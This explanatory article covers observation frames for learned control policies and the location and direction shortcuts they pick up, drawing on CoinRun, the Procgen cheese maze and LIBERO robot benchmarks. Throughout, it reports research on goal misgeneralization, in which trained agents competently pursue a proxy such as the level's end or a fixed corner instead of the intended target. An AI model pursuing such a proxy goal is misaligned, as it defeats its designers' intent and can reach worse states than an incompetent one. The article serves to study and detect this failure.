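# World-frame and agent-centred observations, and the location shortcuts that learned policies pick up

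## World frames, agent-centred frames and location shortcuts

A control policy is a function that maps what a robot or a game character observes to what it does next. Most policies need information about where things are, and the designer has to choose how the input describes position. A world frame measures every position from a fixed point in the environment. An agent-centred frame measures from the agent, so a coin might be three steps to the right. Subtracting the agent's position converts the first description into the second, but the choice still affects what the policy learns. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the rule "go to the right-hand end" earns the same reward as "go to the coin", but only the second rule still works when the coin is somewhere else.

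World frames remain common. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) describe global coordinates as the usual input in object-centric reinforcement learning, where a policy receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. They suspect that the field inherited the habit from early systems and seldom questioned it.

### Policies and how training produces them

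At each step, an agent receives an observation, and its policy turns that observation into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as the definition of the agent's goal. A policy can choose one action for each input or assign a probability to every available action.

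Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, so reaching a goal in five moves scores higher than reaching it in twenty.

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations by an expert, typically a human operator, and needs no reward. Behaviour cloning, the most direct method, takes pairs of states and expert actions and adjusts the policy to minimise the difference between its actions and the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues point out that demonstrating a task to a robot can be easier than writing a reward for it, and safer than letting the robot explore.

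The running example is a grid with seven columns and seven rows, with cell (1, 1) at the bottom left. The agent is in one cell and the goal is in another. The four actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the edge leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, discounted so that shorter routes have a higher return.

### Three frames for the same position

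Let p be the position of an object, p_agent the position of the agent, and φ the agent's heading, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis.

- World frame: p. Origin and axes stay put in the environment.
- Agent-centred frame: p − p_agent. The origin travels with the agent, while the axes keep pointing along the world's axes.
- Heading-aligned frame: R(−φ)(p − p_agent). The rotation R(−φ) undoes the agent's heading, so that "ahead" always points the same way in the input.

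For a displacement (a, b), the rotation gives (a cos φ + b sin φ, −a sin φ + b cos φ). The first number is the distance ahead, and the second is the distance to the left, with negative values meaning right. Suppose the agent is at (2, 3), facing up, and the goal is at (4, 3). The table gives the goal's coordinates in each frame before and after the whole scene, including the agent, moves.

| Frame | Original scene | Scene shifted by (1, 2) | Scene turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise around the agent |
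|---|---|---|---|
| World | (4, 3) | (5, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Agent-centred | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Heading-aligned | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |

Names for these frames vary, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, a study of simulated pedestrians, call the three absolute, relative and egocentric. Other authors use "egocentric" for input that is recentred on the agent but not rotated. Derstroff and colleagues generalise the formula by subtracting the position of an anchor, which is often the agent but can be another object, such as the ball in table football. They also subtract the anchor's velocity from the other velocities.

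A function is invariant if shifting or turning its input leaves its output unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x), where g is the shift or turn. It is equivariant if its output shifts or turns along with the input, so f(gx) = g f(x). *Hierarchical Equivariant Policy via Frame Transfer* (2025) uses this second form for robot policies. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives standard examples of both from image recognition. A classifier should be shift-invariant, outputting "cat" wherever the cat is in the picture. A network that marks the cat's pixels should be shift-equivariant, so that its mask moves when the cat does. Textbooks often write "shift-invariant" when they mean "shift-equivariant".

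On the grid, the action "right" remains correct when agent and goal shift together, so a good policy is invariant to shifts. If the whole scene rotates a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the correct action changes from "right" to "up", so in world axes a good policy is equivariant to turns. A heading-aligned input removes the turn, but if the robot's motors expect commands in world axes, the designer must rotate the policy's output back. As Derstroff and colleagues note, the policy and the rotation together are then equivariant, even though the policy's input doesn't change. This all assumes that the task has the symmetry. Gravity, for example, breaks this symmetry for most turns that tip a scene on its side.

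### How an agent-centred frame reuses experience

A world-frame input on the grid consists of the agent's cell and the goal's cell. The agent can occupy any of 49 cells and the goal any of the remaining 48, so there are 49 × 48 = 2,352 distinct inputs. An agent-centred input consists of the displacement from the agent to the goal. Each coordinate runs from −6 to 6, and only (0, 0) cannot occur, so there are 13 × 13 − 1 = 168 distinct inputs. Each displacement covers 14 placements of agent and goal on average, but the number ranges from 1 for "six right and six up" to 42 for "one cell to the right".

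*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same compression in general terms. Inputs that a family of transformations turns into one another form an orbit, and an invariant function assigns the same value to every input in an orbit. Here the 2,352 placements fall into 168 orbits. Whatever a policy learns from one placement applies to every other placement in its orbit, because the agent-centred input is identical. Derstroff and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Asterix, where a cauldron just to the right of the player produces a different world-frame input at every screen position, so the policy has to learn the same response over and over.

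Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, traced this effect to a network's weights. Charniak's grid also measures 7 by 7, but walls fill the outer ring and leave 5 by 5 free cells. The network receives the whole grid as a list of 49 entries, each recording whether a cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. An agent beside the left wall appears at entry 15 in row 2 and at entry 29 in row 4, so learning not to walk into the wall in row 2 changes the weights for entry 15 and barely helps in row 4. Centring the grid on the agent enlarges it to 11 by 11, or 121 entries, but the agent is then always at entry 60 and a wall on its left is always at entry 59, so what the network learns about the wall in row 2 also applies in row 4.

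Charniak trained policies on 16 layouts using REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that makes an action more probable when high reward follows it. Charniak then tested them on ten other layouts, whose goals were in cells that had never held the goal in training, and repeated the procedure 20 times. Agent-centred policies completed 90% of the test games, compared with 28% for world-frame policies.

### A goal that never leaves the corner

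If the goal stays in the top-right corner, cell (7, 7), throughout training and the agent starts from each of the other 48 cells, at least three rules fit what happens.

"Go to the goal" moves the agent left or right until it is in the goal's column, then up or down until it reaches the goal. "Go to the corner" does the same with cell (7, 7) in place of the goal. "Go up and right" moves the agent right until it is in the goal's column, then up, and has no instruction for moving left or down.

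From a start at (x, y), all three rules make 7 − x moves to the right and 7 − y moves up. They choose the same action in every cell, so they earn the same reward from all 48 starts. Imitation learning could not distinguish them either, because an expert's demonstrations would match all three equally well. Their actions differ only when the goal moves. The last column of the table shows how many of the 2,352 placements each rule solves, including those where the goal happens to lie on the agent's route.

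| Rule | Possible with world-frame input? | Possible with the displacement alone? | Starts solved in training | Placements solved when the goal can be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | yes | yes | 48 of 48 | 2,352 (100%) |
| Go to the corner | yes | no | 48 of 48 | 294 (12.5%) |
| Go up and right | yes | yes | 48 of 48 | 735 (31%) |

"Go to the corner" is a location shortcut, a rule tied to a fixed place. It earns full reward in training because the target happens to be in that corner, and it fails when the target is elsewhere. "Go up and right" is a direction shortcut, a rule tied to a fixed direction, and it works in training for the same reason.

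An agent-centred frame makes the location shortcut impossible to express. If the agent is at (7, 3) and the goal is at (5, 3), the displacement from agent to goal is (−2, 0) and the corner is straight up. If the agent is at (3, 7) and the goal is at (1, 7), the displacement is the same, but the corner is straight to the right. A policy whose only input is the displacement must treat both scenes alike, so it cannot head for the corner in both.

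The argument depends on the word "only". In the study by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the relative observation still includes the agent's absolute position, so a policy could recover the corner from it. Charniak's recentred grid still contains the walls, from which any network that uses them can infer the agent's location. A policy with memory could also work out its position from its past moves. In such cases the agent-centred frame makes the location rule harder to learn, but not impossible.

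A policy can still learn the direction shortcut even with the strictest input. With the goal in the top-right corner, the 48 starts produce 48 displacements, none of which points left or down. The other 120 of the 168 possible displacements never occur. "Go up and right" agrees with "go to the goal" on all 48 and fails on all 120 others. Each start now has its own displacement, so experience from one start is no longer reused at another, and more episodes would only repeat the same 48 cases.

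Charniak's results fit this account. With a single training layout, and therefore a single goal cell, agent-centred policies completed only 35% of the test games, compared with 18% for world-frame policies. On a grid with 5 by 5 free cells, one goal cell can produce at most 24 of the 80 possible displacements. Recentring the input still helped, but the policies had no training experience with the other displacements.

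In a heading-aligned frame with actions also relative to the heading (ahead, back, left, right), the count depends on which way the agent faces during training. If it faces each of the four directions in every starting cell, the same corner goal appears ahead, behind and to either side, and the 48 displacements become all 168. "Up and right" then has no fixed meaning in the input, and the training data determine the rule. But if the agent always faces up, the rotation never changes and 120 displacements are still missing. A frame therefore removes some wrong rules, and which ones remain depends on what varied in training.

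### When the training data leave the rule open

The reward in the corner example was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the goal. But the data fit several rules, so something other than the data has to determine which one the policy learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term inductive bias for all the assumptions that come with a model, such as its architecture. The frame of the input is one of these assumptions.

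Training on more varied levels does not remove a location shortcut if the goal is always in the same place. The usual way to add variety is procedural generation, in which an algorithm produces many different levels from adjustable parameters, such as the layout of the walls or the number of obstacles. A policy trained on thousands of levels cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves. On the 7 by 7 grid, for example, one could generate a new maze of random walls for each episode, and the policy would have to learn to find its way around them. But if the goal stayed in the corner, a policy that learned "go to the corner" would earn as much reward in every maze as one that learned "go to the goal".

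Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. They compare the true goal, the cheese, with a proxy goal, the corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level cannot count against the proxy, however elaborate the maze. Only distinguishing levels, where some policy is optimal for the proxy but not for the true goal, can separate the two. The number of levels therefore matters less than whether the generator varies the feature that distinguishes the candidate rules.

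The general name for the problem is shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, and their simplest example involves location. They trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, although shape would also have solved the task, as would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. When stars and moons appeared in other places, its accuracy dropped to chance.

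Their account also explains why an ordinary held-out test misses the fault. New pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures keep the link between location and category, so the network passes. Likewise, if a designer trained on 38 of the grid's 48 starts and tested on the other ten, with the goal still in the corner, a policy that had learned "go to the corner" would score 100%. To catch a shortcut, the designer needs test data that differ from the training data in a chosen respect.

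Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define shortcuts formally for policies that learn from demonstrations. They divide the factors behind an observation into those that determine the correct action, u, and those that do not, v. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output depends on v. It can learn one when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data. On the grid, u is the displacement to the goal and v is the cell where the agent stands. With the goal in a fixed corner, the cell determines the displacement exactly.

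The same pattern appeared on a real robot. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired a first camera viewpoint with a first instruction, and the other a second viewpoint with a second instruction. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. The viewpoint had replaced the instruction as the cue for which task to do, much as the corner replaces the goal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which deals with the same family of policies, concludes that more data helps only if it adds the missing variation.

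### A wrong goal or a lost skill

After the goal moves, a policy can fail either by walking efficiently to the wrong place or by no longer doing anything sensible. Both failures are possible in the corner example. A policy that has generalised "go up and right" to the 120 missing displacements will go directly to the edge, while a lookup table with no entries for those displacements will move aimlessly.

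Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the first goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one the reward specified. In the game CoinRun, for example, their agent ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. They consider goal misgeneralization the more dangerous failure because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

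To check that the distinction can be measured, they generated four kinds of path on a small grid and tested whether a goal-seeking agent or an arbitrary policy better explained each one. The goal-seeking explanation allowed for every possible goal cell. It scored 99.99% for a path to the correct fixed goal, for a path to the old location after the goal had moved, and for the paths of a robust policy that found the goal anywhere. It scored only 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when its starting cell changed.

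These paths were built to illustrate each case, so the result supports the definition but does not show how often trained policies fail in either way. The calculation also requires a list of candidate goals. This list is easy to write for a small grid but, as Langosco and colleagues concede, quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments. For their game-playing agents, they used the simpler method of moving the target and recording where the agent went.

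## A location learned as the goal: CoinRun and the cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues moved the target in games from Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built the suite to test whether policies learn skills or memorise their training levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The generator varies the layout, artwork and object placement, and the policy sees each frame as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

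In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the level generator varies the platforms, pits and monsters, but it always starts the player at the far left and puts the coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues test policies on new levels from the same generator, so a policy can score high on the standard test by learning either to collect the coin or to run to the right-hand end.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

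Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. For the test, they put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Several agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

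They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and finished at the end wall, and larger shares reduced it further. They also counted how often each agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels, because an agent that dies early also fails to reach the end wall, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

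In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced PPO with a different learning algorithm and used a network with memory, which the original agent lacked. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still ran there, so neither PPO nor the missing memory explains the failure. They also widened the range of coin positions, instead of randomising the coin's position in a share of the levels. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one.

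### The shortcut survived a view that follows the agent

Procgen's `center_agent` setting determines whether the image is centred on the agent or shows the full level. CoinRun uses the centred view, which is the default according to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of the game's original version by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, describes CoinRun as a side-scrolling platformer, meaning that the level slides past as the player moves. The maze game shows the full level in an image that covers a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with padding around smaller mazes.

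CoinRun's input is therefore agent-centred, but the policy still learned a direction shortcut because the coin was to the agent's right in every training level. Similarly, the corner goal on the 7 by 7 grid was never to the agent's left or below it. Recentring the image cannot add training examples in which the goal lies in the missing directions.

The scrolling view probably encourages the shortcut. In a long level the coin is out of sight at the start, so even a policy that seeks coins has to run right until one appears. Running right is therefore most of the correct policy, and stopping for the coin adds almost nothing to the reward during training. Jumper, another Procgen game, avoids this by drawing a compass on the screen that shows the direction and distance to the carrot the agent must reach. CoinRun has no compass, so a policy must find the coin in the picture.

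In each game, the agent learned a shortcut that its view allowed. The CoinRun agent, whose view is centred on itself, learned a rule about direction, while the maze agent, which sees the full maze, learned a rule about place. The games differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison of frames.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will hit some coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had done and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. They then ran a script that had no information about the coin and chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels.

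The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may not come from seeking coins. It had also learned to avoid monsters and pits, so it survived longer and passed more of the level. In individual runs, Armstrong and colleagues saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

A script that always moves right is a weak comparison because it plays worse than the agent. Langosco and colleagues used a better one. They worked out how often a policy that plays normally but cannot see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agent missed somewhat fewer coins than such a policy would, even when its training coins had all been at the end of the level, so seeing the coin may have had a small effect. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in the test levels, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one. The studies' percentages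 are not comparable, since Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ markedly from those of the original study and that it used a different baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues also proposed a proprietary algorithm called ACE as a remedy. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one example image of each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of coins. An agent trained on the average of both candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. Both agents outperformed the script, but they had practised on levels like those in the test, and the standard agent had not.

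### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level. An agent that runs to the end could therefore have learned to move in one direction, right, or to head for a recognisable place, the wall. Both rules produce the same run in any normal level, because the wall stops an agent that keeps moving right.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or pass through and come back. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so it had learned a direction shortcut.

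PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and the two had learned different things. The policy, also called the actor, chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state, and training uses its estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. To find out what raised these estimates, Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

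They also calculated which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell after the agent passed through, but the actor kept moving right. The critic had learned a location shortcut, although it received the same centred image as the actor and shared its image-processing layers. It could identify the place from the wall, so it did not need coordinates.

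Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The two also have different jobs. The actor can play well in training by always going in the same direction. The critic has to estimate how close the reward is, which it can do from the sight of the end wall but not from the direction alone. The critic's estimates are therefore poor evidence of what the policy is heading for. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the correct values.

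### The cheese maze

In Procgen's maze game, the player is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese, which the original game places at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese.

The agent could find its way through a maze it had never seen, and it used this skill to reach a fixed place. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. An agent that only moved up and right would end in a dead end, because that route often runs left or down for a while.

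Langosco and colleagues next placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner and increased the region's side from 1 to 16. At size 1, always going to the corner earns full reward. At larger sizes, this shortcut sometimes misses the cheese and so earns less reward in training. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising because the shortcut no longer fitted the training data exactly.

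CoinRun needed much less variation than the maze, probably because of the shape of its levels. In the maze, an agent could follow a mixed rule of going to the top-right region and then taking the cheese once it is close. This rule loses little reward while the region is small, but it fails when the cheese is down another branch. The equivalent rule in CoinRun, "run right and take the coin when it appears", works almost anywhere the coin is placed, because the agent crosses the whole level anyway. The 2% and 20% figures from CoinRun are therefore a poor guide to how much variation another task needs.

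### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a region of size 5. They selected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

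A statistical model based on three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The distance to the corner mattered most. Removing it from the model lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance would not matter to an agent that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly, because the agent cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, which fits the mixed rule.

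Agents trained with region sizes from 3 to 15 showed similar patterns. Those trained with sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

The network encoded the position of the cheese. About halfway through, it has turned the image into 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the grid position corresponding to the cheese, wherever it was in the maze. To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The contrast was weaker when they averaged over every free square instead of only decision squares, with action probabilities changing by 1.26% and 0.88%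 respectively.

They could also redirect the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze even when the real cheese was elsewhere. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the 11 channels cannot be the only part of the network that responds to cheese.

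These channels store the cheese's position in a world frame, as expected, because the image never moves with the agent. Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference between the layer's values with and without the cheese in one maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was in another maze. The agent then behaved as if it could not see the cheese, but only if the cheese's positions in the two mazes were within about two squares of each other.

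For a designer, the main result is that an agent's network can represent the target's position correctly while the agent goes somewhere else, so finding the target's coordinates inside a policy does not rule out a location shortcut. Not every network stores its targets in such readable channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study that builds on this work, found no specialised channels in its agent.

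### Measuring whether a path has a goal

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition by comparing a goal-seeking "agent" with an arbitrary policy, or "device", on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. They modelled the path to the goal's old location on the maze agent.

The agent explanation assumes that the policy takes the best step towards a goal cell, except for a fraction ε of steps, which are random. The probability it gives a path is an average over all candidate goal cells and all values of ε from 0 to 1. The device explanation assumes that a fixed rule selects each move from the type of cell directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty cell, again with random errors. The probability it gives a path is an average over all such rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation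 than under the device explanation.

| Path | −log probability, agent explanation | −log probability, device explanation | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new start, until the path meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
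| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation. The path to the old location is as clearly goal-directed as the path to the correct goal, so the measure cannot identify the fault without the reward. For the memorised route, the device explanation is about 14 times as probable.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They also require that the policy still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to succeed. Under this definition, if an agent ran past the coin because it could no longer play the level well enough to collect it, the failure would count as a loss of skill rather than a problem with its goal.

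### Which feature becomes the goal

None of these results predicts which shortcut a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to prefer a proxy that is simpler than the true goal or that comes up more often. They illustrate the effect of frequency with a maze of keys and chests, in which each chest takes one key to open and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made a shortcut more attractive in a maze containing both cheese and a dish. They encoded the dish redundantly in the input, which encouraged policies to go to it.

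Features other than position can also replace the goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. The two studies used different images and objects, so a designer should not assume that either preference carries over to a new task.

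The preferences were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices within pairs of objects that they had left out of the calculation. The higher-scoring object was the more popular one in 89.73% of those pairs.

Brown and Young also trained 96 agents on two goals in sequence. After training on the second goal, the agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second did not share them. When the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second goal's new features. The order of training could therefore change the agents' final preferences considerably.

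These experiments varied colour and shape but not location. If location behaves the same way, a policy that has learned "go to the corner" may keep some of that habit after training with the target in other places. The successful remedies in CoinRun do not show whether this happens, because Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position from the start of training.

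## Perturbation tests that expose a location shortcut

A perturbation test changes one thing about the situation, without further training the policy, and records where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin and the cheese. Other changes distinguish between other candidate rules, so it helps to work out where each rule would send the agent before running the test.

### Five tests and their predictions

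Suppose the agent starts at (4, 5) on the 7 by 7 grid, the goal is in its usual corner at (7, 7), and a decoy, an object that earns no reward, is at (3, 2).

- Scene shift: move everything together, agent included. A shift of two columns left and one row down puts the agent at (2, 4), the goal at (5, 6) and the decoy at (1, 1).
- Target move: move only the target, for example to (2, 5), on the agent's left.
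- Swap: exchange the target with another object, so that the decoy is in the corner and the goal is at (3, 2).
- Target removal: take the target away and leave the rest in place.
- Coordinate offset: leave the scene alone and add a constant to every position in the policy's input, including the agent's own.

The table compares the location shortcut "go to the corner", the direction shortcut "go up and right", and a relational rule that depends only on the target's position relative to the agent.

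| Test | Location shortcut | Direction shortcut | Relational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene shift | Goes to the old place, misses | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |
| Target move, to a side where training had targets | Goes to the old place, misses | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |
| Target move, to a side where training had none | Goes to the old place, misses | Keeps going the trained way, misses | Reaches the target |
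| Swap | Goes to the decoy | Keeps going the trained way, and may hit the decoy | Reaches the target |
| Target removal | Goes to the empty place | Keeps going the trained way | No prediction |
| Coordinate offset | Stops short of the target or overshoots it | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |

In this example, the swap does not distinguish "go up and right" from "go to the corner", because both shortcuts take the agent to the top-right corner, where the decoy now is. The scene shift above does distinguish them, because an agent that goes up and right still reaches the goal at (5, 6), while one that heads for the corner walks past it.

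Target removal is the weakest of the five tests. An agent that goes to the target's former location may have a location shortcut, or it may normally find the target and never have learned what to do without one. The test can also be misleading if the designer fills the missing object's entry with zeros, because a world-frame policy then receives a target at the origin, and an agent-centred policy receives one at the agent's own position.

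The coordinate offset is the easiest test to run because it needs no new scene. If the designer adds (2, 1) to every reading, the agent at (4, 5) reads (6, 6). An agent following the rule "go to the corner" moves until its reading is (7, 7) and stops at the real cell (5, 6), two columns and one row short of the goal. But the goal's reading is now (9, 8), which never occurred in training, and a network may behave erratically on unfamiliar numbers whatever rule it has learned. A failed offset test therefore shows that the policy depends on absolute readings, and where the agent stops shows whether it was heading for a fixed place.

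Derstroff and colleagues tested for a location shortcut on ten Atari games by adding the same pixel offset to all object coordinates. With world-frame inputs, a transformer lost 50% of its score and a simpler network lost 44%. With agent-centred inputs, the losses were about 1% and 5%, which they attribute to random variation between episodes. A pixel-based policy has no coordinates to offset, so they shifted the picture by trimming part of its empty border. That policy lost 88% of its score.

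### Why an agent-centred policy passes a scene shift

If everything moves by b, the displacement from agent to object does not change, because (p + b) − (p_agent + b) = p − p_agent. Derstroff and colleagues prove the same for turns when the input is heading-aligned. If the scene turns by an angle α and then moves by b, the agent's heading becomes φ + α, and the new input is

R(−φ − α)[(R(α)p + b) − (R(α)p_agent + b)] = R(−φ)(p − p_agent),

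which is the old input. The policy receives the same numbers and so chooses its actions with the same probabilities, whatever it has learned.

Passing a scene-shift test is no evidence that an agent-centred policy seeks its target. If the goal was always in the corner during training, shifting a training scene moves the agent and goal together, so the policy has already met the displacement between them. Starting the agent elsewhere doesn't help either, because training already covered every start. Only moving the target within the scene can produce displacements that were missing from training, and a policy that learned to "go up and right" fails on those. In CoinRun, where the view follows the agent, this failure appeared when researchers moved the coin.

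The scene shift is still worth running on such a policy to check the input. If behaviour changes by more than chance would explain, the policy is still receiving information about absolute position, perhaps from the walls, a coordinate from which nobody subtracted the agent's position, or a robot's readings of its own joints.

### LIBERO-PRO: robot arms that return to the old place

Researchers have applied these tests most thoroughly to vision-language-action models. These robot policies build on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the usual evaluation covers 40 tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

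Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they were trained on, with shifts in starting positions too small to notice. Their benchmark keeps LIBERO's scenes and changes one factor at a time: the look of the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They ran three widely used models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. They report that current models succeed more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO. In the main position test, which swapped objects' starting positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 did better, with 38% on the Goal suite, but still failed most of the time.

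In one task, the arm had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on air at the usual spot. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. These are single runs, with no count of how often each result occurred, and a policy that reaches for whatever is nearby would also have grasped the soup.

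Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tallied where the gripper first closed for six models on five tasks from the Object suite. Besides the swap, they ran a test that left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. The policy might repeat a movement tied to the scene, or it might send the arm to where the named object used to stand. The second test was needed to distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same spot after a swap.

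| Model | Episodes per test | Swap: closes at the target's old place | Swap: closes on the moved target | New request: closes where the scene's original target stands | New request: closes where the requested object stood in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
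| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

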